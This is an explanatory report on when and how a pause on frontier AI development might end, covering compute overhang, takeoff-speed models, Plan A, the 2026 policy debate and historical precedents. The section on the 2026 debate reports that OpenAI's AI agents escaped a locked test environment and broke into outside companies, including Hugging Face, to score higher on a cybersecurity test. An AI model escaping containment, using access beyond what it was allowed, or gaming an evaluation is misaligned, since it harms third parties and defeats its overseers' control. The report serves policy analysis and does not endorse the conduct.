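# Ending a Pause on Advanced AI Development: When and How to Restart

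## What would it mean to lift a pause on AI development?

A pause on AI development, or moratorium, is a temporary stop to work that makes the most capable AI systems more capable. People may keep using existing systems. Pacing is a milder policy that slows the advance of the most capable systems without stopping it. No general moratorium is in force as of December 2026, though companies have halted some of their own work, and at least one detailed plan for an international pause includes a restart date.

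Lifting a pause means letting the halted work resume, but conditions will have changed since the pause began. Factories will usually have kept making chips, safety researchers may or may not have learned something useful, and a rival who never stopped may have closed much of the gap. When and how a pause ends therefore affects how fast AI advances afterwards, how likely a catastrophe is, and who gains an advantage.

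### How companies build frontier models

The frontier is the capability level of the most advanced AI systems, released or not. Companies advance it with compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems) and algorithms (the methods that determine how much capability a given amount of compute produces). Building a large language model starts with pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from an enormous amount of data. This is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Developers then train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scored well. Inference is running the finished model to do work.

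Training and inference use the same chips, so a ban on training need not leave them idle. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), splits a company's compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, and compute used for one is unavailable to the others. During a pause, the chips can serve customers or run safety experiments, and their owner can switch them back to training on the day it ends.

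Inference also feeds into training, because a finished model can write the code and run the experiments that go into its successor. When AI systems do this work with little human guidance, the process is called recursive self-improvement. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence and found real support for the claim that AI companies are automating their own research. In one open-ended safety project at Anthropic, the company's Claude models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 percent. It was less clear whether such help had sped up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's tests showed capabilities on a new, higher trend line, while tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must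 Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. It could be short, since each gain in capability speeds up the search for the next one. Gan models a takeoff that starts with a system that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model assumes that research on the same compute runs ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months, with the first half of the capability gain taking about 15 months and the second half about three. These numbers describe a scenario, and the 18 months is a judgement Gan borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. IFP lists reasons why progress could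 accelerate less than this. Data might run short, or skills that models learn on checkable problems such as mathematics might not carry over to messier work. But if progress does accelerate this way, the fastest part of the takeoff would come after a pause that begins late in it.

### Who stops, and what stops

The smallest kind of pause involves a single company. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Its competitors were free to continue. Lifting such a pause means that one company resumes its training runs, and frontier AI development as a whole may hardly have slowed in the meantime.

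A national pause covers every company in the country. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that Representative Ro Khanna of California has called for a full pause on self-improving AI. If the United States paused and no other country did, American companies would restart in roughly their old order, but Chinese developers would be closer behind them or already ahead. Companies could also agree to pause without a law, but the law firm Holland & Knight warns that American courts could treat this as an illegal agreement among competitors to restrict output. That is one reason the companies want the government involved.

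If all rivals pause together, the gaps between them can stay the same. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Either side would wreck the deal by restarting early, so they have to agree on a date or a test for when to resume.

Pauses also differ in the activity they stop. A pause on large training runs allows research to continue. UA.News reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January but is still doing smaller-scale research, which it expects will recover part of the lost time. Ending such a pause means starting a training run that engineers have had weeks to prepare, possibly with better methods than they had before.

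A stricter pause would stop all capability research. In the agreement that Gan models, both countries continue only safety research while their stock of compute keeps growing. If both comply, they restart with roughly the same methods as before but many more chips.

The remaining target is chip production, and the closest proposal in American politics is a ban on AI data centres. IFP objects that such a ban would slow AI research and also deny the hardware to every other use. Halting chip production itself would have the opposite effect to a research ban, since algorithms could keep improving on existing machines while compute stopped growing. Much of the restart would then involve factories and building sites, which would be slow to resume.

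Overhang is unused capacity for progress, whether compute, algorithms or money, that accumulates while restrictions hold development back. Scott Alexander, who summarised a 2023 debate among safety researchers and activists in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, explained why it worried many of them. A pause on building models would barely slow the improvement of hardware. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use all the new hardware at once, and progress that might have come gradually, with time to find and fix faults in weaker systems, would come in one jump. The size of the jump depends on assumptions. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a one-year pause would end with four times the compute it began with. Gan also assumes diminishing returns, so research would resume at only twice its old speed, a good deal less than the fourfold growth in compute suggests.

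### Measuring leads and risks

The raw lead is the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. A leader considering a pause has more use for the catch-up time, which is how many months it would stay ahead if it stopped and the follower kept going. The two differ because of diffusion, the part of the follower's progress that comes from the leader's work through publication, imitation or theft. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy and has to do more of the research alone. In Gan's main scenario, a raw lead of six months corresponds to a catch-up time of twelve. Both figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project, not measurements.

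Risk can be divided in a similar way. In Gan's model, a hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. State hazard is the monthly risk from the existence of an AI model of a given capability. Step hazard is the risk from each advance to a more capable AI model, whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause that everyone observes removes step hazard, which returns when the pause is lifted. State hazard continues throughout because the existing AI models are still there.

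A small monthly risk of catastrophe adds up over a long pause. At 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year safely is 0.99¹², or about 0.89, so the chance of a catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent. (The total is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's risk counts only if nothing has gone wrong before.) Over five years, the chance would be about 45 percent. The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a long pause is not necessarily safe. In Gan's model, safety research lowers the monthly risk as the pause goes on, and the danger of a long pause depends heavily on whether real research would do the same.

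### How a pause can end

The simplest way to end a pause is on a set date. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking AI companies to pause for six months. Yet according to Alexander, the organisers of the debate could find nobody to argue for that version. The pause would end on schedule even if nobody had learned anything, and the overhang would remain. A subtler version bases the length of the pause on how far behind a rival is. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could pause for just under two years and still finish first. That works only if someone can tell how close the West is to dangerous AI and how far behind its rival is.

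A pause can also end when developers or governments meet a condition. David Manheim proposed pausing development until there was an agency to monitor AI, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. This ties the restart to something that matters but leaves the date uncertain. In the same debate, Matthew Barnett pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests.

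A staged restart resumes development under limits that loosen step by step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed rules like this, though not for ending a pause. The rules would cap how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people, raise the cap as safety techniques improve, and require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

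The other endings are unplanned. In one, quiet erosion, the rules remain law but stop working. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, expected companies to exploit the legal definition of a frontier model, such as by building models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and using them more efficiently. Cheaper hardware would also make the rules harder to enforce each year. AI capabilities would gradually increase without an official restart, so nobody would have to show that the increase was safe.

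A pause can also end in sudden collapse. One party walks out, or inspectors discover a breakout (a secret advance by a party that agreed to pause), and the others rush to resume. Pressure from countries outside the pause can have the same effect. Belrose argued that as these countries caught up, politicians would want to lift the pause as soon as possible, making a gradual restart hard to manage. Barnett feared that an indefinite pause would either need ever harsher international enforcement or collapse and release its overhang all at once. Neither the date-setters nor the regulators can rule this out, because even a pause with a careful exit plan can collapse before the plan takes effect.

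### The debate in December 2026

The current argument dates from the summer. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It soon had more than 1,300 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

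The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support, rather than a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought this restraint was why so many people could sign. He also quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who criticised the letter for playing down a danger to civilisation.

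Amodei's September essay went further and called for slower progress now. It cited AI's growing part in building its successors and the Hugging Face breach, because Amodei thought a similar breach by a more capable swarm of agents could be catastrophic. Under the essay's plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei was explicit that slowing progress did not mean halting it. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He believed today's models can, and that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He left room for a pause among governments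 but ranked it as the hardest international agreement to reach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call within days. President Trump rejected it, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," though he allowed that some guardrails were possible, according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the warnings a hoax in a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance of the technology, as quoted by the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump has since reached an agreement with several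 companies, including Anthropic, under which they police their own models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build AI safely. Yet according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, the same essay urged Congress to let the government temporarily halt work on models too powerful to contain. The article adds that Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely. Mowshowitz replied on 3 December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause that leaves China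 out. He asked Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party.

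## How fast would AI advance once a pause ended?

AI would probably advance faster after a pause than before it, because some of what drives progress, such as the supply of chips, would keep growing during the pause. Estimates of the speedup vary enormously. In one economic model, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months takes 11 months after a one-year pause. In another calculation, a takeoff after ten years of restraint runs about 600 times as fast. Both results depend on assumptions about how quickly the world builds chips and how much research those chips make possible.

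### The overhang argument

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, expected a pause to restrict AI software but not chip research, which a government could not realistically stop because chips also go into consumer electronics and scientific computers. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought from graphics processors (GPUs, the main chips for AI) doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued during a pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If the limits were then lifted all at once, Belrose predicted a rapid and fairly discontinuous rise in capability, and possibly a fast takeoff.

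Belrose worried about a jump because developers fix their systems by watching how a model behaves, correcting it and trying again. When each model is only a little stronger than the last, they can use an older, well-tested model to help check the new one. A large jump leaves little time for any of this. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) came from such jumps.

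The 16-fold and 256-fold figures include only improvements in chips, but companies also buy more chips every year. If total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it rises 16-fold in two years instead of ten.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, rapid progress follows a cap on training compute only if two conditions hold. First, the limits must disappear suddenly or developers must find a way around them. Second, developers must then be able to catch up with where they would have been without the cap. If the limits stay in place, nobody can use the overhang. If developers can only resume at their old pace, a two-year pause leaves AI two years behind, with no burst of progress.

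A pause could also end suddenly if a court struck down the limits. AI Impacts considered a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable. Belrose thought it likely, and doubted that lifting the limits gradually would fully solve the problem. Developers would still be putting several years of hardware improvements to use in less time than the improvements took to arrive.

### Would chips and algorithms keep improving?

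*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in August 2023, disputes that everything else would carry on as before during a pause. If AI companies could not train larger models, they would want fewer chips. Chipmakers would then spend less on research and new factories, investors would put less money into AI infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. If all of these slowed together, there would be much less unused capacity when the pause ended. The essay concedes that a sharp jump would be less surprising if a pause held back only one input while the others grew at full speed.

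Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that chipmakers were already selling chips for video games before AI companies became their customers, and that people would keep running existing models during a pause. Another thought existing commitments would protect hardware research for a few years, and doubted that a pause shorter than about five years would discourage anyone from entering the field.

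The readers' argument is better than the essay's if the pause is short and lets people use existing systems. Large data centres take a long time to plan and build, so many of the chips that arrive in the first year will be ones companies ordered before the pause began. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. The essay's argument becomes stronger if the pause lasts ten years, because investors would have time to change their plans. Even then, investment might hold up if customers kept paying to use the existing models.

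Algorithmic progress is harder to predict because a pause may or may not cover the research behind it. If a pause only limits the largest training runs, researchers can still look for better methods on small models. One commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimated how much the largest training run could grow over three years. Three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would give a 64-fold improvement, and equally fast progress in algorithms would raise that to 4,096. If the amount companies were willing to spend also doubled every year, the effective size of the largest run could grow about 32,000-fold.

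This estimate depends heavily on its first step, the rate of chip improvement. At the historical rate that Belrose used, chips improve only about 2.3-fold in three years. If algorithms improved by the same amount and spending still rose eightfold, the total would be about 42 instead of 32,000. The essay's reply in the comments also questioned whether companies would keep raising their budgets every year through a long pause.

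### Would developers return to the old trend?

Suppose the chips are available when the pause ends. AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens next. In one, AI progress follows an underlying curve, and developers return to it as soon as the rules allow. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from the point where it stopped. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall between the two but does not know where.

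Suppose a company in 2018 had trained a model with as much compute as OpenAI later used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. If that model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, then progress comes mostly from compute, and a developer with years of saved-up compute could jump ahead when a pause ended. If it would have been much worse, then the methods and experience gained in the intervening years were essential, and a paused developer would have to acquire their equivalents after the restart.

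AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that AI progress would fully catch up after a pause. A huge training run goes better if the team did one a tenth of the size the year before. Progress in AI also brings in revenue, investors, talented staff, useful data and better research tools, which lead to further progress. A pause interrupts these feedback loops, but less so if existing models stay in use, because they can still generate revenue and data and help with any research the rules allow.

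AI Impacts also considered whether other technologies develop a hardware overhang and concluded that they don't. A reader objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may depend mainly on compute, which gets cheaper whether or not AI research stops.

Developers would also need time to use the overhang. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* compares that time with the length of the takeoff that would have happened without a pause. If a gradual takeoff would have lasted two years, and using the overhang also takes two years, researchers have just as long to work with increasingly powerful models. They lose a lot of that time only if developers can use up the overhang in a few months. That is unlikely, according to the essay, because many steps have to happen in order no matter how many chips developers have.

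### Gan's catch-up formula

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) derives a formula whose results fall between those of the two simple models. It uses the same 18-month takeoff and growth rates as Gan's work on international agreements, with compute quadrupling and research capacity doubling every year. Research capacity is how much capability research a company's compute supports each month, before counting any help from better AI. Because it doubles every year, its monthly growth rate, g, is ln 2 divided by 12, or about 0.058.

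Reaching a given level of capability takes a fixed amount of research. Better AI makes research more productive, but the size of this boost depends on how capable the AI is, not on the date. A pause therefore changes when the research happens, but not how much is needed or how much AI helps with it.

Let t_old be the month in which AI would reach some milestone without a pause, and t_new the month in which it does so with one. The pause begins in month z and lasts d months. Without a pause, the research completed by the milestone is (exp(g·t_old) − 1)/g. With a pause, the total has to be the same, but developers do nothing between month z and month z + d. Setting the two totals equal gives:

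exp(g·t_new) = exp(g·t_old) + exp(g·z) · (exp(g·d) − 1)

The last term is the research that developers postponed because of the pause. They do it afterward with more compute, so it takes less time.

If a 12-month pause begins at the start of the takeoff, z is 0 and d is 12. Research capacity doubles in 12 months, so exp(g·12) is 2. Over 18 months it grows by a factor of 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.83. The right-hand side is therefore 2.83 + 1 × (2 − 1), or 3.83. The takeoff ends when research capacity reaches 3.83 times its starting level, after about 23.2 months.

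A 12-month pause thus delays the end of the takeoff by only 5.2 months. The takeoff ends about 11 months after the restart, whereas it would have taken 18 months without a pause. It would still have ended in month 18 if developers had immediately returned to the old trend, and in month 30 if they had resumed at the old rate.

The formula also works for other lengths. In every row below, the pause begins at the start of the takeoff.

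| Length of pause | Takeoff ends | Time from restart to end |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18 | 18 months |
| 6 months | Month 20.4 | 14.4 months |
| 12 months | Month 23.2 | 11.2 months |
| 24 months | Month 30.5 | 6.5 months |
| 36 months | Month 39.6 | 3.6 months |
| 60 months | Month 61 | 1 month |

A longer pause always delays the most capable AI, but it also shortens the time between the restart and that AI's arrival. After a five-year pause, the whole takeoff would take no more than a month. This estimate assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout the pause, a roughly thousandfold increase, so it reflects that assumption more than what is likely to happen.

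In this model, research resumes at twice its old speed after a year's pause, but capability does not jump on the day of the restart. The speed advantage over an unpaused takeoff then shrinks a little, because the unpaused takeoff would also have gained compute as it went on. If the pause comes at the start of the takeoff, the first half of the capability gain takes about 9 months instead of 15, and the second half takes a little over two months instead of three.

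Pausing later shortens the fastest period of progress more than pausing earlier does. If developers stop in month 15, about halfway through the capability gain, and restart a year later, the remaining half takes about seven weeks instead of three months. The pause could still be worthwhile, because safety researchers may learn something useful during the extra year.

### How much the assumptions matter

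Gan assumes that the pause does not affect how fast compute grows. If compute grew half as fast during a one-year pause, doubling only once, and then returned to its old rate, the takeoff would last a little over 14 months from the restart. If compute stopped growing during the pause, the takeoff would last the full 18 months, with no speed-up.

Compute may also grow more slowly in general. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute stock grows about 2.2-fold a year, compared with the fourfold growth Gan uses. With the lower rate in the formula, a takeoff that starts with a one-year pause ends in month 25, about 13 months after the restart. The pause still shortens the active phase, but by five months instead of seven.

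The returns to compute matter about as much. If research speed rose in full proportion to compute, the active phase after a one-year pause would last just under 9 months. If quadrupling compute raised research speed by only about 40 percent, it would last between 13 and 14 months. Under a wide range of assumptions, takeoff after a one-year pause would be somewhat faster than before, but none of these assumptions gives a takeoff in days.

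A slower takeoff gives developers more time to make up the lost research. If a takeoff would have lasted 36 months at full speed, a 12-month pause at the start would delay its end by only two months.

The formula doesn't account for better algorithms that researchers develop during the pause and use afterwards, which would make the restart faster. It also assumes that developers can use all their extra chips on the first day. In practice, they would need time to reassign equipment and prepare training runs, which would slow the restart, although a planned end date would let them do much of that in advance.

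### Forethought's calculation for Plan A

Speed-ups are much larger when restrictions last for years. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In July 2026 the research organisation Forethought examined what would happen if the deal broke down partway through.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares Plan A to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with flammable buildings. Around 2030 the deal stops progress in AI software, but compute keeps growing and making AI more capable. The full pause comes in 2035. The AI Futures Project has compute growing about fivefold a year until 2033, which multiplies it by roughly 100. It multiplies by roughly 100 again after one more year at that rate and six slower ones, so by 2040 the world has about 10,000 times the compute it had in 2030.

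The AI Futures Project also estimates that a tenfold increase in compute makes a software-driven takeoff about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase by 2033 would therefore make it about 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and a 10,000-fold increase by 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast (5⁴). A takeoff that would have lasted a year could take a couple of weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

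Gan's assumption about the returns to compute gives a much smaller speedup. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, each tenfold increase in compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast, rather than five times. Over four such increases, research becomes 100 times as fast, rather than 625 times.

| | If the deal ends in 2033 | If the deal ends in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute since 2030 | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
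| Speed-up at fivefold per tenfold of compute | 25 | About 600 |
| Length of a takeoff that would have taken a year | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Speed-up with the square root of compute | 10 | 100 |
| Length of a takeoff that would have taken a year | 5 weeks | Under 4 days |

The growth of compute is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project gives a range for the years after 2034, and Forethought used the middle of it. The fivefold rule gives a speed-up by 2040 of about 240 at the low end of that range and about 1,600 at the high end.

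Even the smaller figures may be too high, because some research takes time no matter how many chips a developer has. One commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gave the example of an experiment that takes a week to run. More compute allows more experiments in that week, but nobody can use the results to design the next round until it ends. Researchers might find ways around many such delays, but to fit a year of progress into a day, they would have to get around almost all of them immediately.

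Steps that compute cannot shorten would lengthen these estimates, even if they were a small part of the takeoff. Suppose they make up 5 percent of a one-year takeoff, or about 18 days. If the rest ran 25 times as fast, as in the calculation for 2033, the takeoff would last about 32 days, roughly twice Forethought's two weeks. If the rest ran 600 times as fast, as in the calculation for 2040, the takeoff would last about 19 days, more than 30 times as long as calculated. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real share.

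Another commenter thought that training would be the bottleneck. Current models can generate ideas far faster than people, but in this commenter's view they learn difficult new skills only when a developer trains the next model. If AI research keeps requiring such skills, the speed of retraining limits how fast it can advance. This objection would be much weaker if AI systems could learn such skills while working.

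Forethought's one-year takeoff is also an assumption. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimated how much progress AI might make by improving its own software once it had automated AI research. They gave about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and only about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

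A large stock of compute could matter even if no such explosion would have happened in 2030. A shortage of compute for experiments might have kept AI from improving itself quickly then. Forethought points out that chips built during the pause could remove that shortage and cause a fast takeoff.

### Algorithms waiting for use

Companies can continue to study new algorithms under Plan A, but they have to publish them. An international consortium then decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Over several years, this would produce a public collection of powerful methods that nobody was allowed to use. According to Forethought, a party that broke the deal could gain a large advantage almost instantly by using all of them.

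Developers could use this stock of methods sooner than they could fix a shortage of chips, since a developer who already has a data centre needs only to write the code and train the model. The methods would also multiply the effect of the hardware. One that achieves the same result with a tenth of the compute has the same effect as a tenfold increase in chips. If the forbidden methods together gave a tenfold gain in 2033, Forethought's rule would give a takeoff 125 times as fast instead of 25. That gain is hypothetical, and its true size would be hard to know before anyone had tried the methods at full scale.

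Banning the research as well would stop this collection from growing, but developers could still find the undiscovered methods after the pause. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023) explains why such a ban could also lead to a fast takeoff. In the model, capability depends on money spent on training, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Takeoff starts once these add up to a fixed level. If a pause holds software back, AI reaches that level later, with more money and better hardware. Developers then start the takeoff with most of the easy software improvements left to find and a great deal of compute to find them.

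More compute for training also means more AI researchers afterwards, because the chips that trained a model can then run copies of it. In the post's takeoff model, making investment grow three times as fast before takeoff more than doubles the maximum speed of takeoff, compared with a rise of about a tenth when the effect of extra copies is left out. The inputs are partly arbitrary and the post presents its numbers as illustrations, so the results are evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size.

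### How many projects could restart

The danger from an overhang also depends on how many companies or countries can use it. A single project might choose to advance slowly even with an enormous stock of chips, but if there are a dozen capable projects, each has to worry that another will speed up first.

A long pause tends to increase the number of companies and countries that could build advanced AI. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* noted that a limit on the largest training runs would hold back the leading companies while newcomers caught up with what the leaders already knew. Plan A goes further by making all new algorithms public. Growth in compute also increases the number. If the world has 10,000 times as much compute in 2040 as in 2030, a country with 1 percent of it will have 100 times as much as the whole world had in 2030.

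Forethought therefore counts the number of projects capable of a dangerously fast takeoff as a second kind of dry tinder, alongside the maximum speed of a takeoff. To keep that number down, it suggests better security, which would make algorithms harder to steal. Developers could also favour methods that work only with huge amounts of compute, which would be useless to a small secret project. And they could design their software and chips to work together, so that stolen software would run very inefficiently on other chips.

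### Which pauses build up less overhang

A pause that limited only large training runs would probably build up the most overhang, because chip production and research on smaller models would continue and smaller companies would move closer to the frontier. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* guessed that about 90 percent of the overhang problem would remain under such a limit. Stopping all capability research would keep known algorithms from building up, but compute would still accumulate, as it does in Gan's formula.

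If a pause stopped companies from releasing new models but not from developing them, AI Impacts points out that companies would keep learning how to make stronger models. When the pause ended, the public might receive several generations of progress at once, even though progress inside the companies had been smooth.

AI Impacts notes that some ways of slowing AI do not create this kind of overhang. Higher compute prices would lead companies to buy less of it, so fewer chips would be sitting unused when the rules changed. Measures that slow the spread of ideas do not leave chips unused either. AI Impacts would prefer regular safety audits, or perhaps a gradually rising cap on training compute, to a fixed cap that ends after a while.

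A halt to building chip factories and data centres would limit the hardware overhang most directly. One commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* favoured this because the industry could not make up the time lost if a large factory opened five years late, whereas it could catch up on delayed software. A shortage of chips might push researchers to find more efficient algorithms, but AI Impacts doubted this would have much effect, since companies already have strong reasons to look for them.

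Forethought leans towards a version of this approach, in which the world stops adding compute and lets AI improve slowly through better software. Developers would use new methods in a controlled way instead of storing them up, and if the deal broke down, there would be less hardware for a race. The main drawback is that software progress may be more dangerous than hardware progress. Developers with plenty of compute can use very large models that reason in readable text, but those with less may turn to smaller models that reason in internal numbers, which people cannot easily follow. Secret projects can also obtain leaked software more easily than data centres.

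The AI Futures Project's Plan A would allow a hardware overhang but try to make it too dangerous to use. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes the method as mutually assured compute destruction, in which the United States and China keep their data centres where the other could destroy them. The overhang would stay harmless only while both sides believed the threat.

Forethought is not certain which approach is safer, but it argues for starting without the extra chips because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments could allow more data centres later if software progress proved too dangerous, although building them would take time. Reversing a hardware build-up that proved too dangerous would mean destroying data centres and factories that had become enormously valuable.

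## What happened when earlier pauses ended?

Few technologies have stopped for outside reasons and then started again, so there are only a handful of cases against which to test the overhang argument. In most of them, progress resumed at about its old pace or under new rules that slowed it. The main exception is nuclear testing, where rivals stopped for almost three years and then carried out more tests than ever before. The AI companies' own pauses in 2026 have been much shorter, and each covered only part of one company's work.

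### The search for overhang in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for graphs that showed steady growth, then a halt, then growth fast enough to return to the old trend. The search covered several hundred graphs from two collections. One has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced. The other has 21 case studies that track a technology's performance, such as a vehicle's top speed.

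Whenever a technology's progress halted and then surged, Heninger looked for the cause. He counted the case as overhang only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the halt, and the surge came from an important input that had kept improving in the meantime. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and then fully legalised.

Heninger answers "No" to the question in the study's title. The closest example is the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engines had improved a great deal by then. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for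 the first time, and the record rose extremely fast for two years before stalling again just short of the old trend. Heninger adds that very little money went into these cars, and that someone might have used a jet engine sooner if speed records had mattered more.

The graph of fibre-optic cable capacity looks the most like an overhang, but nothing outside the industry caused the halt. Most new generations of cable needed one big change in design, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger improvement. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists reached the limits of one design and then invented another.

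America's ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933 seemed more likely to have been followed by a sudden fall in production costs, since producers abroad kept working and American industry became much more efficient during the ban. Heninger could not find comparable cost figures for before and after, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

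Nuclear power is an example from outside AI of what people expect when restrictions are loosened. Reactors were getting steadily cheaper to build in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates say looser rules could cut costs by a factor of 10, back to their 1960s level, but they do not claim that costs would fall to where the old trend would have taken them by now.

Heninger thinks overhang is rare partly because temporary bans tend to last. When a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it is still there, and the industry that opposed it has less money. When a ban does end, some restrictions usually stay. A ban also drives away investors and skilled staff, and the staff take longer to replace than the investors. Heninger therefore expects AI progress to resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, but considers an overhang plausible enough to worry about.

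### Does cheaper compute make AI different?

The main objection to this comparison is that compute would keep getting cheaper during a pause. But the inputs to other technologies often improve too. Steel, engines and factories all got better during the twentieth century, and Heninger counted industrial capacity in general as an input. AI would differ in how much a developer can gain from compute alone.

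The land speed record supports the objection on this point. It was the only case in which Heninger found an outside halt followed by faster growth. A much more powerful engine makes a car much faster, and if a developer can turn extra chips into a better model just as directly, AI is more like the speed record than like nuclear power.

Jet engines had other buyers, so their makers did not depend on car racing. Chipmakers depend much more on AI companies, so chips could improve more slowly during a pause, though the slowdown would be smaller if existing models stayed in use.

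The number of graphs also makes the study's evidence look stronger than it is. Most of the technologies never stopped for an outside reason, so they could not have shown an overhang. Many of the others have no clear trend, so a moderate speed-up would be hard to see. The study is good evidence against assuming that AI would return to its old trend after a pause, but much weaker evidence about a partial catch-up like the one in Gan's formula.

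### Warships after the naval treaties

One reader of Heninger's study suggested warships as a counterexample. The major naval powers limited the number and size of their battleships by treaty from 1922 until the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier, then built 27 large carriers and more than a hundred smaller ones. Counting a small carrier as 30 percent of a large one, the reader calculated that wartime production was more than eight times the pre-war fleet. The US navy's total tonnage also appeared to grow almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

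Heninger looked up the tonnage of the great powers' navies from 1865 to 2011. The figures seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the others. A naval history blogger then convinced Heninger that the figures were unreliable because they mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserve ships, and at some points seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger found no better data and kept the study's conclusion.

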